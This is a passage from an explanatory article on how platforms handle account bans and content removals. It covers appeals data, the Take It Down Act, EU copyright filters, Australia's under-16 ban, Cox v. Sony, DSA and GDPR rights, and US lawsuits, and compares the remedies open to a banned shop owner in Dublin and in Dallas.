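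Results from smaller services are mixed. Tumblr users filed 8,288 appeals in the second half of 2025. Automattic, Tumblr's owner, granted 42% of them, rejected 48% and classed 10% as duplicates, so many of the appeals had merit. By contrast, almost all appeals from people who had reported someone else's content were invalid. Automattic's *Report Appeals* puts the figure at 159 out of 161 in the first half of the year. The company counts an appeal as invalid if it doesn't challenge an earlier decision, for example when somebody uses it to report something new. The number of these appeals is small, and the problem is more with the form than with spammers.

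A platform can also sort its appeals queue, giving a full review to accounts with years of ordinary activity and a short one to an account that opened yesterday and sent 1,000 identical messages. Identity checks would stop many bots but would also deter activists who need to stay anonymous, so they should not be the only way to get a full review. If software grants an appeal, it could first restore the account in read-only mode, which would let an innocent person retrieve their photos and contacts without letting a spammer send messages.

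Reviewing Facebook's EU appeals for the six months would take about 575,000 hours if each appeal about account integrity took two minutes and each of the others took half an hour. At 900 working hours per person, that is roughly 640 full-time reviewers.

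## What the law requires of platforms

A banned user's right to appeal depends mainly on where they live. In the EU, a platform must explain a ban and reconsider it if the user complains. In the United States, platforms can generally close an account without giving a reason, and users who sue almost always lose.

Other laws push platforms to remove more, because they penalise leaving up forbidden material or letting forbidden users stay, but seldom penalise mistaken removals. Legislatures passed the two kinds of law separately, but platforms have to apply both to the same posts, often with the same software.

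### Forty-eight hours to remove an intimate image

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* explains that one complaint is enough to prove a violation if it shows that someone sent a valid request and the image is still online.

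The short deadline makes sense, because people can copy the image for as long as it stays up. But the Act does little to prevent false requests. The sender only has to sign the request, identify the image, state a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual and give contact details. The person who posted the image has no right to file a counter-notice, and a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is not liable.

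If a wrongful removal costs the platform $100 and a missed violation costs $53,088, the cost rule for bans implies that the platform should remove any image with more than about a 0.2% chance of being a violation. The threshold would still be below 2% if the FTC penalised only one missed violation in ten. The platform also has to remove identical copies, so one false request can take down every copy of a picture on the platform.

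In *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC suggests giving each removal request a number so that victims can follow its progress. This is a good idea, and a number would also help the person who posted the picture.

Suppose a rival of a Dublin swimwear shop pretends to be the model in one of the shop's photographs and sends a US platform a removal request. The platform removes the photograph worldwide within 48 hours. US law protects the platform and gives the shop no way to reply. EU law requires the platform to tell the shop why it removed the photograph and to consider a complaint. The platform can obey both laws by removing the photograph quickly and then checking it properly, but only EU law gives it a legal reason to check.

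### Copyright filters in Europe

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large video and music platforms liable for what their users upload. To avoid liability, a platform must make its "best efforts" to get a licence, to keep out works that rights holders have identified, and to stop removed works from being uploaded again. A platform the size of YouTube needs matching software to do this.

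The directive also prohibits these efforts from blocking lawful uploads, such as quotations, reviews and parodies. Poland argued that the two demands were incompatible and asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duties. In April 2022, the court upheld the duties but ruled that a filter would violate freedom of expression if it couldn't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads. It also ruled that platforms don't have to block material if they would need to make their own legal assessment to know that it is unlawful.

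A full copy of a new film is therefore easy to block, while a ten-second clip in a review usually isn't. Germany turned this distinction into a crude rule that software can apply and uploaders can understand without a lawyer. If an upload combines other material with no more than 15 seconds of a film or song, and uses less than half of that work, the platform must presume the upload is lawful and leave it up while considering any complaint. Clips as short as those in the dispute between ANI and Mohak Mangal could have stayed online under this rule.

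Article 17 pushes platforms to filter uploads. When a platform blocks one, the article also gives the user a right to complain and requires a person to review the decision.

### Five million accounts in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep children under 16 from having accounts. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, reported that platforms removed 4.7 million accounts in the first half of that month (*Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*). They had removed over 310,000 more by March, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact*.

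These totals greatly overstate the effect on children, who can have several accounts, open new ones or get past the age checks. In an eSafety study of more than 4,000 children and families, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, so about four in five of those who had accounts still had at least one.

None of these figures shows how many of the closed accounts belonged to people who were old enough to keep them. If 2% did, platforms wrongly closed about 100,000 accounts. The age law allows fines against platforms that let children stay but sets no matching penalty for shutting out adults.

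In response to the remaining accounts, the government announced in June 2026 that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). A Senate committee supported the increase in August, when it was still a bill (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026). By October, the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Hutchinson, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*, 2026). The added pressure may well keep more children off the platforms, but it also gives the companies a reason to close an account whenever they aren't sure of the owner's age.

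### Cox v. Sony and repeat infringers

US copyright law has recently moved the other way. Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an internet service provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. They relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026).

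On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company is liable for contributing to someone else's copyright infringement only if it intended to (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). The plaintiff has to show that the company encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it isn't enough.

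Sony had argued that this reading would make part of section 512 pointless, because Congress wouldn't have needed to protect companies that terminate repeat infringers if they weren't otherwise liable. The Court answered that section 512 creates extra defences and doesn't itself make anyone liable for serving known infringers, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026).

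Internet providers now have much less reason to cut off a household because of accusations of copyright infringement. The ruling probably changes less for YouTube, which stores the videos and sells advertisements on them. A company can still be liable in other ways, such as by profiting directly from infringement that it has the power to control. YouTube therefore has good reason to keep the protection of section 512, which requires a policy on repeat infringers.

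But the ruling may let platforms be more careful. If Cox reduced the cost of ignoring a valid notice from $10,000 to $1,000 in the earlier invented example, the threshold for removing a video would rise from about 1% to about 9%. With less money at risk, a platform could ask for evidence before issuing a third strike.

### What the Digital Services Act gives the person removed

The European Union's *Digital Services Act*, or DSA, also covers American companies that direct their services at people in the EU, for example by advertising or offering customer service in a local language. Its protection starts with the reasons for a decision. When a platform removes a post, limits its reach, stops payments or closes an account, it must tell the user:

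- what the penalty covers and how long it lasts
- which facts the platform relied on
- whether software detected the violation or made the decision
- which law or rule the user broke, and why the platform thinks so
- how to challenge the decision

The user must get this explanation by the time the penalty takes effect. An exception for deceptive commercial material posted in bulk saves platforms from having to explain themselves to spammers, but a platform that mistakes a shop for a spammer may also decide that it doesn't have to give the shop an explanation.

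The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means, according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A platform can still automate the original ban completely. "Supervision" is also vague. An employee reading each complaint would clearly satisfy it, but a platform might argue that one employee overseeing thousands of automated answers does too.

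Platforms must also give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely only on automated tools, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* sets out. Jasmine Ault, who could get replies only from Meta's chatbots, lives in Canada, where this rule doesn't apply.

If the complaint fails, the user can go to a certified dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases.

The DSA also requires platforms, after a warning, to stop processing notices for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones, and to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal material. In both cases the platform must consider the number of abuses, their share of everything the person has submitted, their seriousness and, where possible, the person's intent. A simple strike count doesn't do this, because it treats three illegal posts out of 10,000 the same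 as three out of three. The rule on notices would help against someone like Christopher Brady, who invented his copyright claims, but would do little about a news agency that files claims over ten-second clips of its own footage, since those claims are at least arguable.

### The drivers whom software dismissed

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, can apply to the original ban as well as the complaint. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If a platform relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

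The EDPB (2025), the board of Europe's data protection regulators, recognises in its guidelines on how the GDPR and the DSA interact that finding and disabling illegal content may involve processing personal data. When it does, both laws apply to the platform's moderation software.

The best-known test of Article 22 concerns drivers for the ride services Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a Dutch district court agreed in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that ruling for most of the drivers. Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, so the court treated the account closures as automated decisions. It also rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding an explanation. When Uber still failed to give two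 drivers enough information, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

The appeal ruling matters to social media users because the court looked at what reviewers actually did, so a platform can't avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "confirm" on every ban. But the drivers lost their work, which made the effect on them easy to prove. A court might not consider the loss of an account used for jokes significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

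Dutch judges have since applied Article 22 to a social network. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in favour of Danny Mekić, a researcher, after X made his account harder to find without telling him. The court treated the restriction as an automated decision with significant effects. In a second case, it found that X had broken the DSA by failing to explain the restriction properly or give him a useful point of contact.

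### Why US users seldom win

Banned users in the United States face three obstacles: the contract, a law called Section 230, and the platform's own right to free speech.

A platform's terms usually let it close accounts at its discretion and limit its liability. In November 2025, a man who could no longer advertise his business on Facebook lost his lawsuit, Karam v. Meta. Goldman explains in *Another Facebook Account Termination, Another Failed Lawsuit* that Facebook's terms provide the service "as is" and exclude claims for lost profits, which are usually a banned business's main loss. European courts are less willing to accept such terms. In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook's rules on blocking accounts were invalid because they didn't guarantee users notice, reasons and a chance to respond.

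Section 230, passed in 1996, says that an internet service is not to be treated as the publisher of what other people post. People usually associate this rule with lawsuits over posts that a platform left up, but courts also use it to dismiss lawsuits over removals and bans, because deciding what to remove is part of a publisher's job.

The First Amendment doesn't stop Meta from banning users or removing their posts, because it restricts the government, and judges have repeatedly held that Meta is a private company. It also protects Meta's own expression from the government. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in expression when it decides which posts to include in a feed, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. A law that forces a platform to restore accounts may therefore violate the platform's First Amendment rights.

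#### Recent lawsuits

On 28 April 2026, two judges in the same California federal court dismissed separate lawsuits over account bans. Andrew and Tristan Tate, influencers known for their views on masculinity, had sued over six Instagram accounts and claimed $50 million in damages. Jason Ligon, a candidate for the Georgia state senate, had sued without a lawyer after Facebook pulled his advertisements and permanently suspended his accounts. In its emails, Facebook gave a range of possible reasons, including trademarks, copyright and fake images of other people.

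Ligon argued that the moderation algorithm was Meta's own content, which would have put it outside Section 230. The judge disagreed, because a company that uses an algorithm to help decide what to publish is still acting as a publisher. If other courts follow this reasoning, it won't matter to a banned user's case whether a person or a program closed the account.

The judges disagreed about whether Section 230 bars claims over broken promises of notice and appeal. The Tates' judge held that it barred those claims too. Ligon's judge held that sending a notice or running an appeals process isn't publishing, so a user could in principle sue over a broken promise. Neither the Tates nor Ligon could point to such a promise. The law professor Goldman sides with the first judge in *Meta Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal Lawsuits*, because a platform only has to give notice if it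 has decided not to publish something. The second judge's view seems better for users because it would let them enforce a fair procedure without letting a court choose what the platform publishes, but it also gives platforms a reason not to promise notice or appeals.

On 30 October 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against a Canadian news site that had sued Meta for breach of contract over its cancelled Facebook account. Section 230 protected Meta because the company had acted as a publisher, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*.

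In a newer lawsuit, Joe Thomas, who sells epoxy countertops in South Carolina, is seeking $75,000 from Meta for disabling some of his business's Facebook pages. He had let Meta's own AI agent, Muse, run the pages, and Meta's moderation system flagged the agent as a suspected hacker and disabled them, according to a 404 Media story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026). Thomas says he lost at least $25,000 worth of work. His complaint may be stronger than most if he can show that Meta invited him to connect the agent, but he still has to overcome Section 230 and Facebook's terms.

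Most ban cases end before a judge refuses the platform Section 230 protection, but users who get that far may now have more bargaining power. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in California v. Meta that a company can't immediately appeal such a refusal. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that services, including small ones, will have to fight long and expensive lawsuits.

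Small claims court has worked better for some people, because even a weak claim takes a company time to answer. In 2024, Engadget interviewed five people who had sued Meta there, and three had got at least one account back. Five cases are too few to estimate anyone's chances, and they are weak evidence of how a judge would rule on the law.

### One ban in Dublin and Dallas

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Dublin and a woman in Dallas each run a swimwear shop alone. A platform's classifier mistakes their catalogue photographs for sexual solicitation, and the platform closes both accounts on the same morning without human review.

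| What the owner wants | In Dublin | In Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the ban | From the platform, by the time the ban takes effect | Only what the platform chooses to tell her |
| A reply from a person | From the platform's contact point, with no fixed deadline | No general right |
| A new decision | From the platform, promptly but with no set number of days; she has six months to complain | Only under the platform's own appeals policy |
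| Human intervention in an automated ban | From the platform under the GDPR, with a response within one month, or three if the request is complex | No general right |
| A copy of her personal data | From the platform, within one month, or three if complex | From the platform under Texas privacy law, within 45 days, or 90 if it extends the deadline |
| An outside opinion | From a certified dispute body, normally within 90 days, but not binding | No equivalent body |
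| A binding order or compensation | From an Irish court, with no fixed date | From a US court, with no fixed date and little chance of success |

The Dublin owner should read the platform's reasons first. If the platform has named the photographs and the rule, she can explain that she sells swimwear and attach her catalogue. She can send her complaint and her GDPR request on the same day, but she should make the GDPR request in her own name because the GDPR protects people, not companies. If the platform doesn't resolve the problem, she can also complain to Ireland's media regulator or its Data Protection Commission.

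A platform can keep a shop owner's account closed while she challenges the ban, which is a serious gap in her rights. If the shop earns €200 a day through the account and the dispute body takes 90 days to rule in her favour, she loses €18,000. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users seek compensation, but only for losses caused by a breach of the DSA. If the platform gave proper reasons and considered her complaint carefully, it could still be wrong about the ban and owe her nothing under that law.

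The Dallas owner can use the platform's appeal form, ask for her data and go to small claims court. Texas privacy law applies to her as a consumer, so it may not cover the shop's customer messages. A Texas law from 2021 would require the largest platforms to explain why they removed a post and to decide complaints within 14 days, not counting weekends. Technology companies challenged it, and in Moody the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the law was constitutional, so she shouldn't rely on it.

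If the platform uses a single appeals system worldwide, the Dallas owner may benefit from European law. But the company doesn't have to do this, and it can save money by offering human review only where the law requires it.

### Enforcement and the paperwork objection

The European Commission can fine very large platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. Its first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not wrongful bans. In preliminary findings against Meta in October 2025, the Commission objected that Facebook and Instagram didn't seem to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. The objection matters because a swimwear seller can't correct a classifier's mistake if the appeal form has no room for her explanation.

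Critics object that duties like these produce paperwork without improving decisions. The EU's database of moderation decisions partly supports this objection, since it contains entries as implausible as X's and omits the results of appeals. Software can also write a statement of reasons as easily as it can ban someone. If every statement says only that the account "doesn't follow our rules", the platform has produced the paperwork without explaining the decision to the user.

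Formal rights can also favour people who already have money and confidence. Goldman suspects that right-wing plaintiffs are overrepresented in US lawsuits over bans, though he hasn't counted, and warns that people with majority characteristics may use procedural protections to entrench their position. Douek's concern with systems leads to a different criticism, that a platform could answer every complaint politely and on time without fixing the classifier that caused them.

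The objection that the DSA gives users little more than paperwork is much weaker for complaints, through which EU users got back almost 50 million posts and accounts. Some users would have got them back without the DSA, since the large platforms already had appeals.

Regulators could make statements of reasons more useful by testing whether they explain the bans. They could take a random sample of 1,000 account closures, give the statements to people who have never seen the accounts, and ask them which post or behaviour led to each ban. If these readers can't identify the cause from a statement, the account's owner probably couldn't either.
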